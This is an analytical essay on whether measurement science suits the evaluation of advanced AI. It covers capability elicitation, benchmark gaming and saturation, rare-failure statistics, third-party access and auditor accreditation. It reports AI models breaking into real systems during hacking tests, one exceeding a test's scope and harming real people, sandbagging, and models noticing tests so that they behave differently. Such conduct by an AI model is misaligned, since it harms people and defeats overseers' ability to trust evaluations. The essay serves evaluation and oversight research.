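The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned part of the list into fuller guidance, released around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. That guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who test models for companies and governments. It covers automatically scored tests, mostly of what models can do. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of uplift and tests of how a model tends to behave, although the members may return to these and plan to work on agents next.

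Its most useful advice is about capability elicitation, which means adjusting the prompt and settings until a test shows what a model can do. The SQuAD2.0 scores show why elicitation matters. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt and then reports the best score will overstate the model's ability, because the best score is partly luck. The members call this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation, and recommend splitting the questions into three sets.

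With a benchmark of 200 questions, an evaluator might divide them like this:

- **Exploratory set, 4 questions:** The evaluator tries things out by hand and reads the answers closely.
- **Tuning set, 146 questions:** The evaluator compares prompts and settings, and keeps a record of each change and its effect.
- **Evaluation set, 50 questions:** The evaluator doesn't look at these until the prompt is final, then runs them and reports that score.

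Suppose the evaluator compares 20 prompts on the tuning set, each with a true accuracy of 60%. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/146), or about 4 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, so the winning prompt will appear to score about 68%. Its expected score on the 50 untouched questions is 60%.

Setting questions aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. A score on 50 questions has a 95% interval of about 14 points either way, compared with 7 points for all 200. The guidance suggests putting 70 to 80% of the questions in the tuning set, which seems too many for a small benchmark unless the evaluator expects to try many prompts. The members acknowledge in a footnote that these percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. With 5,000 questions, an evaluator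 could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the result.

Withholding questions was also the main safeguard in NIST's speech tests of the 1980s, but a neutral party held those questions, whereas here evaluators have to keep them from themselves. The guidance takes the three-way split from a protocol by the British institute, and machine learning practitioners have long routinely split data this way.

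The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members have also written separately about some of the open questions. Canada favours openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or cheat on a test. France advises evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. France's advice is the strongest sign in the Network's work of the reasoning behind the deliberate-choice explanation, under which governments test AI to decide what to do about it.

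### Why "safety" went and "measurement" came

The sequence of events in Washington is the best evidence that the renaming was a political accommodation. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A month later, NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. The word "safety" disappeared from the US institute's name in June and from the Network's in December, at a meeting that CAISI hosted. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans seeking American cooperation to talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety without calling it "AI safety". The Network's other members may have reached the same conclusion.

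NIST later renamed its AI Safety Consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with task groups on "AI measurement science and evaluation", and said that the change would help it carry out Trump's AI action plan, as The National (2026) reported on 1 June. Nobody has published a comparable statement about the Network, or evidence that the Americans demanded a new name. The British had also dropped "safety" from their own institute's name in February 2025, so they may not have needed much persuading. But several members kept the word in the names of their own bodies. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the "Safety Unit" of the EU's AI Office among the contributors to the Network's series. These members seem unlikely to have wanted "safety" removed from the joint name unless another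 member objected to it.

The new name also described much of the work fairly well. The members put methods ahead of results in all three joint tests, while "safety" was still in the name, so they could drop the word without cancelling much. The new name fit the rest of the agenda less well. In July 2025 the members were still publishing research plans on AI-generated content, and in their last two joint tests they checked whether models would help with crime. A year later, their guidance left out tests of safeguards. The name therefore matched only part of what the members had been doing, and their published work has narrowed since they adopted it, although one guidance document is limited evidence.

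NIST's influence is easier to see in the network's guidance than in its name. The guidance mentions NIST's draft AI 800-2 about ten times and takes its three principles for designing a test from it: comparability, external validity and cost control. This clearly shows a measurement institute's methods reaching bodies with no background in metrology. But NIST published the draft in January 2026, after the renaming, so it can't explain the choice of name. At most, the guidance's use of it could show that the members were receptive to NIST's way of thinking. The new name fits both "measurement science", a phrase NIST had used for years, and "science of evaluations", the name the British institute had already given to a research strand.

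The members also took little from metrology itself. Their term for what a test is meant to measure, "measurement construct", is closer to the language of psychology than to the metrologist's "measurand". Only three of the 27 works in their bibliography are NIST publications, while British institute staff wrote or co-wrote about three times as many. The metrologists who worked on the language and agent tests came from France, including Agnes Delaborde of the metrology laboratory LNE, who contributed to both. Even when the members rely on AI 800-2, they don't always adopt its terms. NIST calls adjusting prompts and settings "performance optimisation", but the Network's guidance uses the British institute's term, "capability elicitation".

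## Does the measurement approach suit the safety of advanced AI, and what does it leave out?

Measurement works best for AI when people agree on what a system is for and can check its answers. Government safety institutes mostly have a harder task: judging whether a very capable model might do something dangerous that it has never done in a test. Metrology can partly help with this, but someone still has to act on the results.

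### The case for metrology

In its position paper, NPL argues that applying metrology to AI would provide comparable results, stated uncertainty, independent testing and a sound basis for standards and regulation. If laboratories agree on their methods, a buyer can compare two products that different laboratories tested. If the laboratories also state the uncertainty of their results, the buyer can judge whether the difference is worth paying for. Metrology institutes have no AI products to sell, so they can work with competing companies without favouring any of them.

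Regulators need this groundwork. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, list several parts of the EU's AI Act that rely on benchmarks, including the rules on which general-purpose models count as posing a "systemic risk", a label that brings extra duties. If the benchmarks are poor, officials will put some models in the wrong class, even if the law is well written.

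NPL's projects show that its experience is strongest with AI that is part of a measuring instrument. They include systems that interpret heart traces, look for disease in mammograms and classify pollen. In each case, evaluators can compare the AI's answer with a fact, such as whether the patient has cancer. NPL expects most interest from closely regulated fields like healthcare and aerospace. This experience is less useful for deciding whether a chatbot would help someone plan a cyberattack.

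NPL acknowledges that scientific thoroughness makes metrology institutes slow, and that they have less money and fewer staff than the big technology companies. It also expects most institutes to need outside partners for work on AI's social effects. Slowness could be a serious handicap, because a company can release a new model while an institute is still collecting comments on how to test the last one.

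The independence is also only partial. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence, because CAISI tests models under agreements with five developers. A government tester has no commercial stake in the result, but it may worry about losing access to the next model. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) describe another route for influence, through companies that make and sell AI and also help design the evaluations, which then serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

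### What would a score be traceable to?

Perhaps the most basic objection is that AI has no unit and no stable quantity to measure, so results cannot be traced to a reference. Metrologists can reply that they already measure quantities that exist only because of an agreed procedure.

Rockwell hardness is one. A machine presses a diamond cone into a piece of steel with a small force, then with a large one, then returns to the small force and records how much deeper the cone has gone. On the common C scale, each 0.002 millimetres of extra depth takes one point off 100:

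hardness = 100 − depth / 0.002 mm

A dent 0.08 millimetres deep therefore means a hardness of 60. A different cone or force would define a different scale. Laboratories can still trace the force and the depth to SI units, and they check their machines against steel blocks of known hardness.

An AI benchmark could work similarly if its definition included the questions, the prompt, the software settings and the marking rules. Under that definition, the British and American teams measured different quantities on SQuAD2.0 because they used different prompts, which would explain the 9-point gap between their scores.

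But the comparison has two weaknesses. Engineers care about hardness because long experience links it to properties such as strength and resistance to wear, and few AI benchmarks have a similar record. Also, a steel block stays much the same between tests, while a company can change a model without changing its name, or train it on the test.

The reply also depends on people being able to agree on a procedure, and they haven't agreed on one for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims is premature, because companies don't yet make structured claims that an auditor could check.

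Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, doubts that there is a fixed quantity to measure. In 2022 she asked Google's LaMDA model nearly equivalent questions about the importance of family, using words such as "important", "not important" and "unimportant", and got different answers. She concludes that a prompt partly creates the answer it seems to reveal, so a benchmark helps shape what a model appears to be.

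The evidence is from an old model and the conclusion is stronger than a metrologist needs to accept. Johnson's own benchmark averages over several wordings, and that is also how a metrologist might deal with the problem. Suppose five reasonable wordings produce scores of 58, 61, 63, 66 and 72. They average 64, with a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. If the choice of questions adds an uncertainty of 4 points, a score from one wording chosen at random has a combined uncertainty of:

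√(4² + 5.3²) ≈ 6.6 points

Averaging all five wordings reduces this to about 4.7. The result is steadier, but someone still has to decide which wordings are reasonable, and no national standard can settle that.

### A problem for psychologists?

Critics also say that the pressing problems belong to the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring things that cannot be observed directly. Drawing on psychological testing, Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score supports a wider claim only together with further assumptions, which the researcher should state and test. Their four steps are to define the claim, list the conditions under which it would follow from the score, look for evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

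A hypothetical model refuses 98% of 1,000 harmful requests in a test, and its developer wants to claim that it is safe to release. The test supports that claim only if the requests resemble what real attackers ask, real attackers give up about as easily as the testers did, and a 2% failure rate is tolerable. But the evaluator might find that real attackers try up to 20 phrasings of a request. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker willing to try 20 times would succeed about a third of the time. The evaluator should then narrow the claim to something like "the model usually refuses a harmful request the first time".

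The same caution applies to low scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which every model poorly predicted how young people's lives would turn out. Some researchers wondered whether such outcomes were inherently unpredictable. To conclude that, they would have to rule out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information about the families. Likewise, a model's failure at a dangerous task may mean only that the testers used a bad prompt.

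Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* says that people often claim more than good scores support. For example, they take success on Olympiad problems as proof of expert-level mathematical reasoning. Keller and colleagues at CAISI use a similar example.

CAISI can fairly say it has taken this criticism into account, since about half of its open questions concern validity. This is a good response to the charge that measurement agencies think only like physicists, but a weaker one to the charge that they lack the right people, because CAISI has listed the questions but not yet answered most of them.

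Disagreement about what evaluation is for makes the job harder. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six schools with different aims and habits. Researchers who build benchmarks usually report averages because they want to compare systems, while those who run safety evaluations often look for the worst case. An average can badly mislead a safety official. If a model refuses 99 kinds of harmful request every time and always complies with the hundredth, its average refusal rate across the 100 kinds is 99%, but anyone who knows the hundredth kind can get the model to comply every time.

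### Tests that wear out

Benchmarks also lose their value with use. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, test questions that leak into training data, tests that don't measure what their developers claim, and gaming of results. More than half of the publications date from 2023 or later.

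The review by Eriksson and colleagues is good evidence that the problems with benchmarks are varied and that experts in many fields worry about them. It can't show how common the problems are, because the team started from well-cited critiques, followed the citations, and kept only papers that were mainly about flaws in benchmarks. Even so, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, reach a similar view of fixed benchmarks, and add that the alternative, designing a new test for each case, rarely works on a large scale. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, and have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of tests their employers advertise.

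Two of the flaws listed in the review matter particularly for safety. Developers can deliberately make a model underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. Scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with general ability, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice critics call "safetywashing".

In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) connect the gaming of benchmarks to Goodhart's law, an idea from monetary policy. People judged by a measure start working to raise their score and neglect what the measure was supposed to track. Developers are under strong pressure to do this because a high score sells models. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

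Saturation, in which models do so well on a test that its scores no longer distinguish them, is a different problem. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model still made some mistakes, but METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests and said it would need more hard tasks. It relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated by August.

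Metrologists are used to replacing worn-out references, and test makers can replace worn-out tests. To keep results comparable, they can run several older models on both the old test and the new one, much as exam boards put some old questions in a new exam. Withholding questions protects against leaks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that goes further, using cryptographically secure environments that can let an outsider test a private model without the developer seeing the questions.

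Keeping tests secret does not prevent saturation, so someone has to keep writing harder tasks, and tasks that challenge the best models now take experts a long time to write and check. The difficulty is greater for AI agents. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report from a workshop that many existing practices suit agents badly, because agents act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals, and they call for a research roadmap on measurement. Tabassi led NIST's work on its AI risk framework before she moved to Brookings, so this criticism comes from someone who knows the measurement approach well and wants to extend it.

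### Rare failures

A test that finds nothing wrong is weaker evidence than it seems. If a failure has a probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a useful rule of thumb:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles ten million requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure.

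Failures have been rare in some real tests and common in others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, or roughly one case per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have had a 98% chance of finding no such cases.

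Failures were frequent in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Forty-three runs were plenty to reveal a failure rate of about 21%, so the evaluators needed the right test more than a larger sample.

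### Models that notice the test

Some models can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive system with this ability could look harmless in an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. Repeating the evaluation won't help, because the sample will still be unrepresentative. Cotra raises a related worry about the benchmarks that companies use to check whether models pursue the intended goals. Good scores may only mean that training taught the models to game the benchmarks.

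After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI and Anthropic disagreed over why newer models had behaved better. The two possible explanations were improved training and awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Repeating the test couldn't settle the disagreement, because the models would be expected to behave well in either case.

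METR's October review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most direct assessment of whether such methods are good enough. The report had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low. It reasoned that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was unlikely to have escaped notice, and that the company's safeguards would probably catch some of what remained. The report listed as a limitation that the models' awareness of being evaluated might be more widespread than Anthropic believed.

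In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

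METR's review was fairly light. It judged an argument using Anthropic's own internal report, without new tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers agreed because the models' abilities were limited, which is more worrying than any single criticism because that reason will stop holding as models improve. METR had already found in June that its hardest tasks couldn't measure the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities.

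Metrologists have some experience with products that detect tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut emissions during them. Researchers measured much higher emissions when they drove the cars on real roads. The equivalent for AI is to study models in real use, or in tests that models can't distinguish from real use, and to look inside the network for signs that a model has detected a test. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the deeper access this requires. The comparison is limited because engineers can read a car's software, but researchers can only partly interpret a neural network.

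Evaluation is still useful despite these limits. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both mistakes. A bad result usually deserves more weight than a good one. The nine failures in AISI's tests proved that Mythos 5 could behave dangerously, whereas 43 clean runs would have been weak evidence that it could not.

### Results without consequences

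Even a sound measurement isn't enough to make a decision, because someone also has to say in advance what result would be unacceptable, get enough access to find out, and have the power to act. The best available evidence suggests that companies often don't respond to outside findings, at least not publicly.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, traces what happened after 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contain 1,120 findings, of which 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and might point to a safety hazard. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met stricter criteria for significant risk, the company had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that it linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings,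 but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a company may fix a problem quietly or announce a fix without crediting the people who found the problem. Companies sometimes respond strongly when the news is bad enough. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026.

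Thresholds don't help much if the company sets them and judges whether it has crossed them. The company can then change its own standard, which a shopkeeper selling by the pound cannot do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous risk report, possibly for good reasons.

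Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) offer a partial reply, arguing that American law already provides the mandate and authority for more rigorous evaluation through existing rules on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and government purchasing. An agency could refuse to buy a system that had failed a proper test. Failing would then have some consequences without a new regulator, although the company could still sell the same system to everyone else.

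### Access and accreditation

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model comes too late. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't learn about by prompting the model.

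But giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee useful findings, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. For example, Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for its next project there, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. They still can't check the reasoning, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

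More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish, disclose the terms of their access and accept no payment that depends on the findings. They also want each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree.

Practice has lagged behind. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He still praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

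Personal ties are another difficulty. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the forum's separate rules on independence, saying that their employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also cannot deal with an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will mean no invitation next time. Even if every evaluator were honest, companies could keep inviting the gentler ones.

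The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse as a remedy. It would accredit auditors, oversee them, and assign them to companies, which would pay through an opt-in fee. If a company can't choose its auditor, an auditor gains much less by pleasing it. The proposal is modeled partly on financial auditing, where a board with government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' accounts. Its weakness is that a company that expects a bad audit could stay out, because the fee is opt-in.

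Congress could address that by imposing a legal duty. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the bill would create a market for verification, with its own engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

Accreditation is the part of these plans that a measurement agency could most easily take on. NIST already accredits testing and calibration laboratories in other fields through a voluntary programme. But to accredit AI auditors, it would need agreed methods to assess them against, and Cotra says no such methods exist for the risk of losing control of AI.

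### Work that measurement can't do

Making models safer is a separate job from measuring how safe they are. A test can show that a safeguard failed, and a good test can show where, but researchers still have to invent something better. This is why Britain funds alignment research as well as testing. A measurement institute can help by checking whether a proposed fix works, which is very useful because a model may only appear to have improved.

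Investigating incidents also takes different skills and powers. An investigator starts from a particular failure and needs the records, the staff's accounts and the history of the model. Air crash investigators don't have to rely on the airline to decide which flight records matter, but the recent AI inquiries depended heavily on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a group of transcripts, and it found the fourth incident only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found no further incidents as serious, but the company was using its own model to investigate its own models.

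Enforcing limits is the task furthest from a measurement laboratory's work. A state inspector who finds an inaccurate scale in a shop can order the shop to stop using it. NIST's AI centre can tell the government that a model is dangerous, but it has no power to stop the developer from releasing it.
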